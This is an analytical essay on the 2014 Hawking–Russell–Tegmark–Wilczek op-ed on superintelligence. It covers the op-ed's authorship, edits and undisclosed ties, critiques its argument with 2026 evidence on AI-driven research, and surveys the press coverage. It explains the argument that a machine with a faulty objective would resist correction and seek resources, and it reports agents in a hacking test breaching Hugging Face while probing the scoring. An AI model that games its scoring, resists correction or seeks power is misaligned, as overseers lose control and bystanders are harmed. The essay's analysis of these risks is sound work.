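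He is vaguer about the writing, and does not say who had the idea, who produced the first draft, or who approached Hawking and Wilczek. No known account by Tegmark seems to answer these questions. The op-ed covers many of the same topics as the Beijing slides: fast progress, an arms race, no limit except physics, Good's 1965 argument, the best and worst cases, and what people should do now. Those parts look like Russell's. The sentence about particles being arranged to compute better than they do in human brains looks like Tegmark's, because he had made the point in very similar words in his own Huffington Post article that January. No passage can be linked as clearly to Hawking or Wilczek.

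Russell and Tegmark probably wrote most of the op-ed, and Hawking and Wilczek probably read it, perhaps changed it, and agreed to sign. This is a guess based on resemblances, which could also arise because co-authors borrow each other's favourite phrases. Hawking and Wilczek could have joined through existing connections. Wilczek was Tegmark's colleague in the physics department at MIT, and Hawking sat with Tegmark and Russell on the advisory board of a Cambridge research centre.

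Whoever drafted the op-ed, Russell had the most to lose by signing it. Unlike a cosmologist who warns about AI, he was telling the public that his own field might endanger humanity. He writes that from then on he was "publicly committed" to that view. He had already expressed it in talks to colleagues in Beijing and pensioners in Dulwich, but the op-ed put his name next to Stephen Hawking's in a newspaper.

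### The two versions

The Independent published its version on 1 May, twelve days after the first. The main differences are these:

| | HuffPost, 19 April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" | Hawking's name, then a quotation ending "are we taking AI seriously enough?" |
| Order of authors | Hawking, Tegmark, Russell, Wilczek | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark, Wilczek |
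| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing intelligent machines | "potentially our worst mistake ever" | "potentially our worst mistake in history" |
| Autonomous weapons | an example of near-term risk; they choose "their own targets" | the only near-term risk; they choose "targets" |
| What the aliens send | "a text message" | "a message" |
| Who does serious research | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
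| The Cambridge centre | "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" | "Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

Most of these changes are ordinary newspaper editing. Somebody updated the opening, switched to British spelling, corrected the name of the Cambridge centre and changed the ungrammatical "what can we do" to "what we can do". The authors' names are now in alphabetical order. The argument, the examples and the claims about what AI might one day do are the same in both versions.

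A few of the cuts weaken the piece. Without "text message", the reply that the authors imagine humanity sending, "OK, call us when you get here", loses part of its joke, which was that people would answer the most important news in history as if a friend were running late. Without "small", the four institutes sound more substantial than they were, which weakens the complaint that the world was neglecting the subject. The shortened last sentence is the biggest loss, because it makes everybody equally responsible, which in practice is not very different from making nobody responsible. The missing phrase, "Scientists, industrialists and generals", was the closest the authors came to naming the people who were building the technology and deciding how to use it.

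The headline matters more than any of these. The first headline named no author and stated the purpose of the piece. For *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the editors at The Independent attributed a quotation to Hawking alone, using words that do not appear in the article. Under the headline they repeated the "biggest event" line but credited it to "a group of leading scientists". According to Cameron, this subtitle seemed to trouble commentators most. A reader who saw only the top of the page would have learned that Stephen Hawking was worried about AI, and would have had no reason to think that a computer scientist had supplied the "biggest event" line.

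### The four institutes

Near the end of the op-ed the authors say that hardly anyone does serious research on these questions outside four organisations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the oldest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it changed its name in 2013. It worked on the mathematics of making very capable AI safe, largely outside the universities. Its office was in Berkeley, the city where Russell teaches.

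Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its philosophers and scientists studied existential risks and other questions about the very long term, and AI was a growing part of their work. The university closed the institute in 2024.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. It studied dangers from several technologies, including AI.

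The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was about a month old and had not yet held its launch event. Tegmark had founded it in March 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics.

The four groups were connected and had not each noticed the danger independently. Tallinn helped to found two of them and also gave money to MIRI. People who worked on the subject tended to know one another, and the authors belonged to the same circle. CSER announced the op-ed as the work of its "advisors" Tegmark, Russell and Hawking, joined by Wilczek. That spring, the new Future of Life Institute listed Wilczek on its scientific advisory board, along with Hawking and Russell. All four authors therefore had a formal tie to at least one of the organisations they were recommending. Their links to FHI were looser, though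 Russell had invited one of its researchers on to his Beijing panel.

Neither newspaper mentioned any of this in its author notes, although The Independent's editors did correct CSER's name.

Whether the omission was improper depends on what the authors stood to gain. Advising a non-profit research centre is normally unpaid, the op-ed contains no request for donations, and CSER advertised the ties within weeks. People join the board of a centre on existential risk because they already worry about existential risk, so the posts do little to explain the authors' opinions. The authors were in a similar position to a doctor who writes about smoking and also advises an anti-smoking charity, which isn't corrupt.

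But the doctor would usually mention their tie to the charity, especially when recommending it by name. The omission affected two things that a reader might reasonably have taken from the article. The first is its judgement about where serious research was being done. The four were assessing organisations that they advised, including one that Tegmark ran. They rated FLI too highly, because a month-old institute that had not officially opened could not have produced much research. The Future of Humanity Institute, in turn, told its readers that the op-ed had cited its work, when the op-ed had only included the institute in a list.

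The four famous names also gave the op-ed weight. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek sat on overlapping boards and had probably discussed the subject with one another, so they are closer to one source than to four. If they had reached the same conclusion separately, as the phrase "a group of leading scientists" suggests, their agreement would be fairly good evidence that the conclusion deserves attention.

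The writers' ties to the Future of Life Institute don't affect whether their argument is right. The op-ed was ordinary advocacy, but it didn't disclose those ties. The editors could have done so in fifteen words by adding "Tegmark is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which the other authors advise" to the notes.

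## The op-ed's argument, premise by premise

The op-ed opens with its conclusion, that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction is potentially the worst mistake in history. The reasons are scattered over the next six paragraphs. In order, they make an argument with four premises:

1. No law of physics prevents matter from computing better than human brains do.
2. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, which could set off an explosive transition.
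3. The short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all.
4. Hardly anyone is doing serious research on the problem.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that early research would help. If nothing anyone did in 2014 could have changed the outcome, ignoring the machines would have been harmless, however badly things went later. The passages on autonomous weapons and jobs aren't part of this argument, because neither of those problems, though serious, would plausibly be the last event in human history.

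### Possible, but when?

Taken literally, the first premise is easy to satisfy, since a pocket calculator already does arithmetic better than any brain. The argument depends on the stronger claim that matter can outdo brains at what brains are good at, such as planning, inventing and persuading. The mathematician Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on black holes, argued in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* that human understanding depends on physics no computer can reproduce. But even if Penrose was right, a brain is made of matter, and engineers might one day build something else that uses the same physics.

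A bigger problem is that physical possibility alone gives very little reason to prepare for something. No law of physics forbids a crewed voyage to another star, but nobody is planning for the consequences of one.

The usual reply is that brains already exist, whereas starships don't. Evolution produced the human brain without any plan, and it runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Its fastest nerve signals travel at little more than 100 metres a second, while signals in a wire move at a good fraction of the speed of light. It would be surprising if no other arrangement of matter could do better. Still, people had always been able to see from birds that heavy objects can fly, and they did not build a working aeroplane until 1903. The existence of brains is a good reason to think that more capable machines are possible, but it is not a basis for predicting when they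 will be built.

In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from 2014 or later, Russell used a story from nuclear physics to answer the claim that superintelligence would never happen. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against trusting an expert who says "never", but it is only one case, and optimists about AI have often been wrong too. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

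Russell listed "It's right around the corner" among the misconceptions about superintelligence, and said that few AI researchers thought it was imminent. He argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict, so a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term" is reason enough to start work. The op-ed is less explicit about timing. It refers only to "the coming decades", and the first premise can't make that more precise.

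### Good's explosion and diminishing returns

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The op-ed calls an explosive transition only "possible", which is much easier to defend.

"Unquestionably" was too strong because Good's argument shows only that each machine could build a better one, not how much better it would be. Research in most fields gets harder over time because people find the easy ideas first. If the same is true of designing intelligent machines, each improvement might be smaller than the last.

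Whether repeated self-improvement has a limit depends on how the gains change from round to round. Suppose, for illustration, that the first round makes a machine 10 units better on some scale of ability. If each round yields half the gain of the last, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20 but never reaches it. If each round instead yields 1.1 times the gain of the last, the total grows without limit.

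| Each round's gain, compared with the last | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.98 | 20.00 | 20 |
| The same | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 | None |
| 1.1 times | 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 | 159 | 11,639 | None |

If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total after *n* rounds is *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), for any *r* other than 1. When *r* is less than 1, the total levels off at *g*/(1 − *r*).

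All three machines fit Good's description, since each builds a better successor every time, but only the third produces anything like an explosion. The op-ed gives no reason to expect one case over the others. Bostrom did address the question in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it, divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. Improvement may get harder, but a machine that does its own research also adds to the effort, so the outcome depends on whether the difficulty or the effort grows faster.

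Diminishing returns would not make the machines safe, either, because an intelligence explosion could level off well above the human level. If the first machine matched the best human researchers, a further 20 units might be a slight improvement or one as large as the gap between a beginner and a chess champion.

The table also leaves out time. If every round takes a year, the third machine ends up improving by about 10% a year, which would be remarkable for a national economy but slow for an intelligence explosion. If instead the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years and the total goes to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that this runaway growth is impossible unless the time for each round falls rapidly towards zero, and found it harder to achieve than recent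 economic models had suggested. He also described an intermediate kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a particular date. Training a model and manufacturing a chip both take time, so the intermediate kind seems the more realistic worry.

### The feedback loop in 2026

In 2014 nobody could test any of this, because no AI system did a noticeable share of AI research. By 2026 companies were using AI throughout their research, and economists had begun trying to measure the feedback.

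*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models progress in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Each advance uses up an easy idea, which usually slows later progress, but it also makes AI systems more capable, so they can help find further advances.

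The model combines the two effects into a single number, the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If the number is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no researchers or chips. Below 1, the growth rate falls, and at exactly 1 it stays constant, so growth is exponential. This test is stricter than the one in the worked example. With rounds of equal length, the machine whose gains grow by a tenth each time settles at exactly 1, so it never passes this test.

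To see whether AI progress could sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, and their figures imply that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which means about 15% more research for each point.

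The actual figure appears to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI, a gain of about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would have needed to be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought even the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate, and concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

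Cunningham and colleagues also admitted they had "almost no evidence" about the most important quantity, the effect of more capable AI on research effort. The 9% is an average over the whole period, so if the early points added almost nothing and the later ones a great deal, the newest models might already be above 15%. They thought the effect was growing and did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

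The feedback could also run into a bottleneck. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until somebody improved the other stage. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could have a similar effect, as could AI speeding up only those tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics.

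Newer evidence is less reassuring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out seven weeks after the economists' paper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and also employs Cunningham, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

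A doubling would be a large effect, but the estimate is shaky. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the test results are analysed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. And a doubling does not pass the economists' test, which is whether progress would keep accelerating with staff and computing power held fixed.

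Anthropic went further than METR in one respect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing of 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In documentation dated the day before, it said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

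GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper dated 28 September 2026, argues that automating AI research might compress years of progress into months. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Because a company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more.

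The paper's argument is about what would happen after AI had taken over most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop as it stood, so both could be right. Hinton and the others also acknowledged that an explosion might never come. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists their reasons: limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate fully, and diminishing returns.

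The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the step from millions of AI copies to an intelligence explosion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he looked at experiments in which many AI agents worked together on a problem. Extra agents solved more problems in less time but added little on the hardest ones, and the benefit of each additional agent fell quickly. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might mostly have the same mediocre ideas. Naam acknowledged how few such experiments there were. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he had also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's findings have since weakened that argument.

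The op-ed's second premise has held up, mainly because it was so modest. Machines now help to improve machines, as Good expected. It is still unknown whether this will lead to explosive improvement, but researchers can now collect evidence on the question, and the best estimates are not far from the threshold for an explosion.

### Why a machine would get out of control

The weakest part of the op-ed is the step from a powerful machine to an uncontrollable one. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons nobody understands. The very next sentence in The Independent's version says that the long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". But the list contains only abilities. A machine that could manipulate a president might never do so, and they give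 no reason why it would. Many readers probably filled the gap with the explanation they knew from films, that the machine turns evil.

Russell and Bostrom both gave a better explanation elsewhere in 2014, Bostrom in his book and Russell in a short essay for the website Edge that November. It rests on the badly chosen objective that Russell later described in the New York Times, and Russell's slides fill in the steps, roughly like this:

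- People give a machine an objective, such as curing cancer.
- The objective leaves out some of what people care about. If the machine's score depends only on how soon it finds a cure, it gives no weight to whether patients agree to take part in its experiments.
- A machine that is very good at maximising its score will often push whatever the objective left out to an extreme. Experimenting on millions of people against their will might produce a cure sooner.
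- For almost any objective, the machine is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its objective unchanged, and acquires money and computing power.
- A machine with a faulty objective therefore has a reason to resist correction, and one that is more capable than its operators might manage it.

Russell said we need to assume "only competent decision making". Bostrom added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so making a machine more intelligent would not by itself make it kinder.

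The argument assumes a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed objective, but engineers might instead build a system that answers questions and then stops. Russell considered this and did not know whether a superintelligent question-answerer could work without some part of it planning and directing its own computations. Vinge's point about competition also applies, since customers will pay more for a system that does a job than for one that only describes how to do it.

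Another objection is that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would understand what people meant by "cure cancer". It probably would, but it could understand what people want without acting on it, as con artists do. The misaligned-goals argument establishes a serious risk, though not that every superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Two or three sentences on it would have helped the op-ed more than the list of things machines might do better than people.

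The op-ed also separates the short term from the long term too sharply. Who controls AI would still matter if people solved the technical problem of controlling it, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could serve a dictator. Hinton and his co-authors warn in their paper that an intelligence explosion could turn a company's or a state's modest lead into a decisive one.

Failures of control have already occurred with AI systems that are not superintelligent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacks carried out by autonomous AI agents in 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation that August concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. This resembles Russell's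 argument on a small scale, since a system pursuing a score did something harmful that its developers had not asked for, but it was very far from a permanent loss of control.

Expert judgements of the danger in 2026 vary. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, was more alarmed. He saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His view deserves attention because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but it is one person's judgement.

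### How neglected was the problem?

The fourth premise was roughly true in 2014, but Hawking and his co-authors exaggerated it. They asked whether the experts were "surely doing everything possible to ensure the best outcome" and answered "Wrong", which makes the experts sound as if they had never thought about it, but some had. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main American society, convened a panel of AI researchers on the long-term future of their work. Most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, though they recommended more research. They may have been wrong, but that is different from being complacent. Horvitz later became Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and in 2026 he co-wrote the paper warning about an intelligence explosion.

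One could also defend the neglect because nobody in 2014 knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so research on controlling one might easily have been wasted. Some of it was at least badly aimed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked largely on idealised reasoners that could prove theorems about themselves, and this mathematics has had little direct use in making today's language models safe.

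Russell replied that waiting would make the problem harder. Commercial and military momentum would only increase, while researchers would need years to develop shared concepts and standards, and governments would need even longer to agree on rules. Some of the early ideas also proved useful. In his slides, Russell suggests that machines should learn what people value by observing their behaviour. A related method, in which developers train a model on people's preferences between its answers, later became a standard part of making chatbots.

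By 2026 the premise was no longer true as written, because much of the research had moved from non-profit institutes into companies. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects by the autumn and was moving more than 100 others. That reassignment probably involved more people than the op-ed's four institutes combined employed in 2014.

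Such figures are hard to compare, however, because companies define safety work broadly. Anthropic's projects covered monitoring and computer security as well as research on how to align a model's goals with human values, and the company said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Fixing a flaw that hackers could use to steal a model is worthwhile, but it isn't what Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek meant by research on whether people can control a superintelligence.

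Having more researchers hasn't given the public much information either. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems to do their research, one of the quantities they needed for their test. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside the companies and require the companies to report how far they have automated their research. Both papers suggest that in 2026 evidence that outsiders could examine was scarcer than people working on the problem.

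### The aliens' message

The op-ed's best-remembered argument for taking the problem seriously is a joking comparison with an alien arrival. The authors ask whether people would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on" if a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They say that this is "more or less what is happening with AI".

The alien analogy came from Russell, who had already used it in his Dulwich talk in 2013. His slides show an email with the subject line "Contact", warning the United Nations that the aliens will arrive in 30 to 50 years. The UN's automatic reply is "Humanity is currently out of the office". This may be an earlier form of the op-ed's joke, but the copy of the slides in circulation cites a magazine article from 2014, so it could also be a later one. It is funnier than the op-ed's version and more accurate,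 because an automatic reply means that nobody has read the warning.

People would start preparing decades before the aliens landed, even without knowing exactly when they were coming or what they wanted, so uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive is a poor excuse for waiting. The comparison also makes it easy to imagine something more capable than people. Nobody would expect to manage a superior civilisation by unplugging it, though many people have suggested this for computers. The aliens would not need to be hostile to be dangerous, since people have driven many species to extinction without hating them.

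The aliens in the op-ed's joke have told everyone that they are coming. The case for expecting superintelligence rests only on arguments and forecasts, which a person could reasonably doubt while taking a message from aliens very seriously. The joke therefore depends on the point that sceptics most want to dispute, that superintelligence is coming.

The bigger difference is that people build AI systems, whereas they would have no control over what the aliens were like or when they arrived. Engineers choose what data to train an AI system on, test it before release, and can study its failures before making the next one. They can also decide not to make the next one. Anthropic did something similar in the autumn of 2026, when it postponed training its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards.

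The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people will keep this advantage for some time. Even if AI does every research task that somebody can clearly specify, he expects people to remain responsible for the work in between, such as deciding which tasks are worth doing. He considers that bottleneck useful because it gives people chances to check what the machines are doing. He worries about a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors without people.

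AI companies may also be unlikely to stop even if they can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that stops alone mainly gives up its place to a competitor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown, as The Indian Express noted, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. The alien case is easier in this respect, because most people would be on the same side and nobody could earn billions by helping the fleet arrive sooner.

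### Would it be the worst mistake in history?

The op-ed gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Judging how bad it would be to ignore the problem requires one, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose superintelligent machines have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and serious research would cut that to 0.9%. About 7 billion people were alive in 2014, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 7 million lives.

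"Expected" here means an average over many such gambles, though in any single one either everyone dies or nobody does. This is still the ordinary way to compare precautions, and few research programmes could do as well. If the work cost $100 million, another invented figure, that would be about $14 per expected life saved.

On these numbers, ignoring the problem would be a terrible mistake, but not the worst in history. The Second World War killed perhaps 60 million people, and most of the decisions that led to it were mistakes. Ignoring the problem would be as bad only if the research would have reduced the risk by almost nine-tenths of a percentage point. The op-ed's description of it as the worst mistake makes more sense in hindsight. If machines did kill everyone, and research that people had neglected would have prevented it, that neglect would be far worse than any earlier mistake.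 The word "potentially" makes the op-ed's sentence true, but also weaker than it sounds.

Many people who worry about existential risk would say that 7 million is far too low because it leaves out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born, which could be trillions of people. Counting them makes almost any reduction in the risk look more important than anything else anyone could do.

Critics bring up Pascal's wager here. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even someone who doubts God's existence should try to believe, because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. But the same reasoning works for any god, including one who punishes people for believing in the wrong one. It also lets a tiny probability justify almost anything if the stakes are big enough. A critic can say that the op-ed relies on the same reasoning,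 with extinction in place of hell.

The reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that in any given year, and this isn't considered Pascalian. The calculation above also doesn't depend on infinite stakes or trillions of future people, since it counts only those alive in 2014. If the risk is around 1%, the case for research rests on ordinary reasoning about risk.

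But the argument depends on how large the risk is. With a risk of one in a million, the same research would save 700 expected lives, and many other causes would have a better claim on the money. No one in 2014 could measure the probability, and the op-ed's only reasons to think it isn't negligible are that superintelligence is physically possible and that an intelligence explosion might occur. The wager objection therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that the argument needs an estimate of the probability, which the op-ed never gives. Someone who had considered the question and put the risk at one in a million would have been disagreeing about that probability, not dismissing the risk as science fiction.

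Pascal's problem of competing gods has a more practical counterpart here, because delaying AI could also do harm. According to the op-ed itself, AI might help to eradicate disease. About 55 million people died in 2014. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten (another invented figure), each year of delay would mean about 5.5 million preventable deaths, almost as many as the number of lives the research would be expected to save. The same assumptions therefore support research alongside AI development much more strongly than they support stopping development. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek asked only for the research. Russell states in his slides that work on control should be part of AI, as work on containment is part of nuclear fusion research.

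## How the press and AI researchers responded

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had asked for more research. On 2 May 2014, the day after The Independent published their op-ed, Andrew Leonard wrote in Salon's *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014) that Hawking thought developing real AI could be "our worst mistake in history". The op-ed had used those words about dismissing the idea of intelligent machines, and did not call building them a mistake. Leonard also left out the other three authors. Over the next week or so, many other writers made one or both of these changes.

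### Four authors become one

The Huffington Post version had attracted little notice. Bloggers such as Wei copied parts of it, and a few organisations with ties to the authors told their followers about it. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* named all four men and referred to "very plausible risks". The Future of Humanity Institute also named all four, but misspelled Hawking's first name as "Steven". MIT News credited only Tegmark, omitting Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in the same physics department, and summarised the article as a plea for more money to study "the robotic revolution".

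After The Independent's editors put Hawking in their headline, other outlets also reported the story under his name. Danielle Haynes of the news agency UPI wrote one of the more careful reports, published on 3 May. She named Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in her second paragraph and quoted the passage about neglected research in full. UPI's headline was "Stephen Hawking: Dismissing artificial intelligence would be a mistake", which is almost exactly what the op-ed argued. The website Space Daily carried the same report under a more alarming headline, *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (Haynes, 2014).

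Other writers were less precise. *Dr Stephen Hawking warns on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), in the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle, said the mistake was dismissing *Transcendence* itself as science fiction, although the film is science fiction. It also said that creating AI could be humanity's last great moment, but omitted the op-ed's condition, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

By 5 May the tone had become more excited. Alex (2014), in *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, joked that the physicist wasn't afraid of black holes and called the article "his op-ed". Elizabeth Kreft's article for TheBlaze was titled *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014), though the op-ed does not contain the word "robot". Kreft mentioned "three colleagues" without naming them and attributed the jointly written sentences to Hawking, including the answer "Wrong"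 to the question about whether experts are doing everything possible.

Some reporters named all the authors but still changed the argument. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* credits the four, but its headline presents AI itself as the possible mistake, when their warning was about complacency. The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'* made the same change and also described AI as a possible "harbinger of humanity's doom". TechRadar's writer attributed to the scientists a forecast that computers would probably become more powerful than the brain in "the coming decades". They had said only that the achievements of 2014 would probably look small compared with what the coming decades would bring.

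Renstrom, in *Stephen Hawking Warns Against Artificial Intelligence*, strayed furthest from the op-ed by telling her readers that Hawking was warning people against developing AI at all. The trade magazine Electronic Design, by contrast, kept the argument and mentioned the other authors in its headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*.

| Outlet or writer | Who gets the credit | What the mistake would be |
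|---|---|---|
| Haynes | All four | Dismissing the threat of AI |
| Electronic Design | All four | Dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction |
| TheBlaze | Hawking and "three colleagues" | Dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction |
| Deccan Chronicle | Hawking | Dismissing the film as science fiction |
| The Christian Post | All four | AI, in the headline; dismissing it, in the text |
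| io9 | All four | AI, in the headline |
| Salon | Hawking | Developing AI |

These examples can't show what share of the coverage was wrong, but they do show how easily the error could happen. The op-ed says it is tempting to dismiss the machines, then continues in a new sentence that "this would be a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake in history". If an article about a film in which a computer takes over the world quotes only the second sentence, most people would think "this" means building the machines, not dismissing them.

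The error reverses the op-ed's practical advice. If the mistake is dismissing AI, researchers should study it and can keep building it in the meantime, whereas if AI itself is the mistake, they should stop. In a 6 May notice from Cambridge's philosophy faculty, Moss correctly described the article as a call for more research on possible risks, but far fewer people read the faculty's notices than read Salon.

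Even specialists began to credit Hawking alone. On 11 May, Payne (2014) linked to the article from Robohub, a website for robotics researchers, under the title *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*, though these readers might have been expected to care that a well-known computer scientist had also signed it. After the reprint, the Future of Humanity Institute posted a second notice that began with "Stephen Hawking warned" and omitted the co-authors, whom the institute had named a week or two earlier. Its staff presumably knew that Hawking's name would attract more readers.

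At least one publication gave Tegmark the credit. The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST* says in its introduction to an interview with him that he had "recently rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries" to give the warning. The magazine was promoting Tegmark as the keynote speaker at a conference that June, and it doesn't explain what the rallying involved. Still, its account fits the other signs that Tegmark and Russell did most of the work.

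### Did anybody care?

James Hamblin discussed the Huffington Post version in "But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?" (The Atlantic, 9 May) and asked why such a warning from these scientists had interested so few readers. At about the same time, *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Humanity’s Worst Mistake?* (Mysterious Universe, 2014) observed that when Hawking spoke, "the international press listened".

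Both were right, because they were describing different publications of the same article. The Huffington Post piece had drawn little attention in twelve days, but the Independent's version reached a news agency, American political websites and an Indian newspaper within five days. The wording was nearly identical, so the quality of the argument can't explain the difference.

The two publications don't provide a clean test of how much Stephen Hawking's name mattered, because the Huffington Post also listed him first among the authors. The Independent added a headline with his name in it, a photograph, and the standing of a national newspaper that journalists elsewhere watch for stories. Any of these could have made the difference. The headline is the most likely cause, since nearly every later report began with "Stephen Hawking", but the evidence doesn't rule out the others.

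Hamblin's complaint also remains partly valid despite the wave of coverage. A reporter can easily write that a famous man is frightened without considering, or making readers consider, whether he has good reason to be. The stories by Haynes, TheBlaze, io9 and TechRadar quote only the op-ed. No reporter on those stories seems to have telephoned Russell, who would have been the obvious person to ask.

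### Readers who were already worried

Many of the people who discussed the Huffington Post version on one web forum had been thinking about superintelligence for years, and they were mostly delighted. One called the article the biggest endorsement their cause had received.

These readers were more pleased to see Russell's name on the op-ed than Hawking's. One, a former Berkeley student, was startled that Russell had signed and thought it a big deal, because AI was his field and he had never seemed prone to pet theories. The same reader gave little weight to the physicists, who were writing well outside their fields. Another was sorry that Peter Norvig, Russell's textbook co-author, hadn't signed, and thought Norvig was lukewarm about the subject.

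They were less happy about the venue. One wasn't sure that appearing in the Huffington Post, amid celebrity gossip, counted as a win, and another wished the op-ed had appeared in a more respectable publication. One did run it on 1 May, and within days editors at both respectable and less respectable publications were writing that Hawking was terrified or freaking out.

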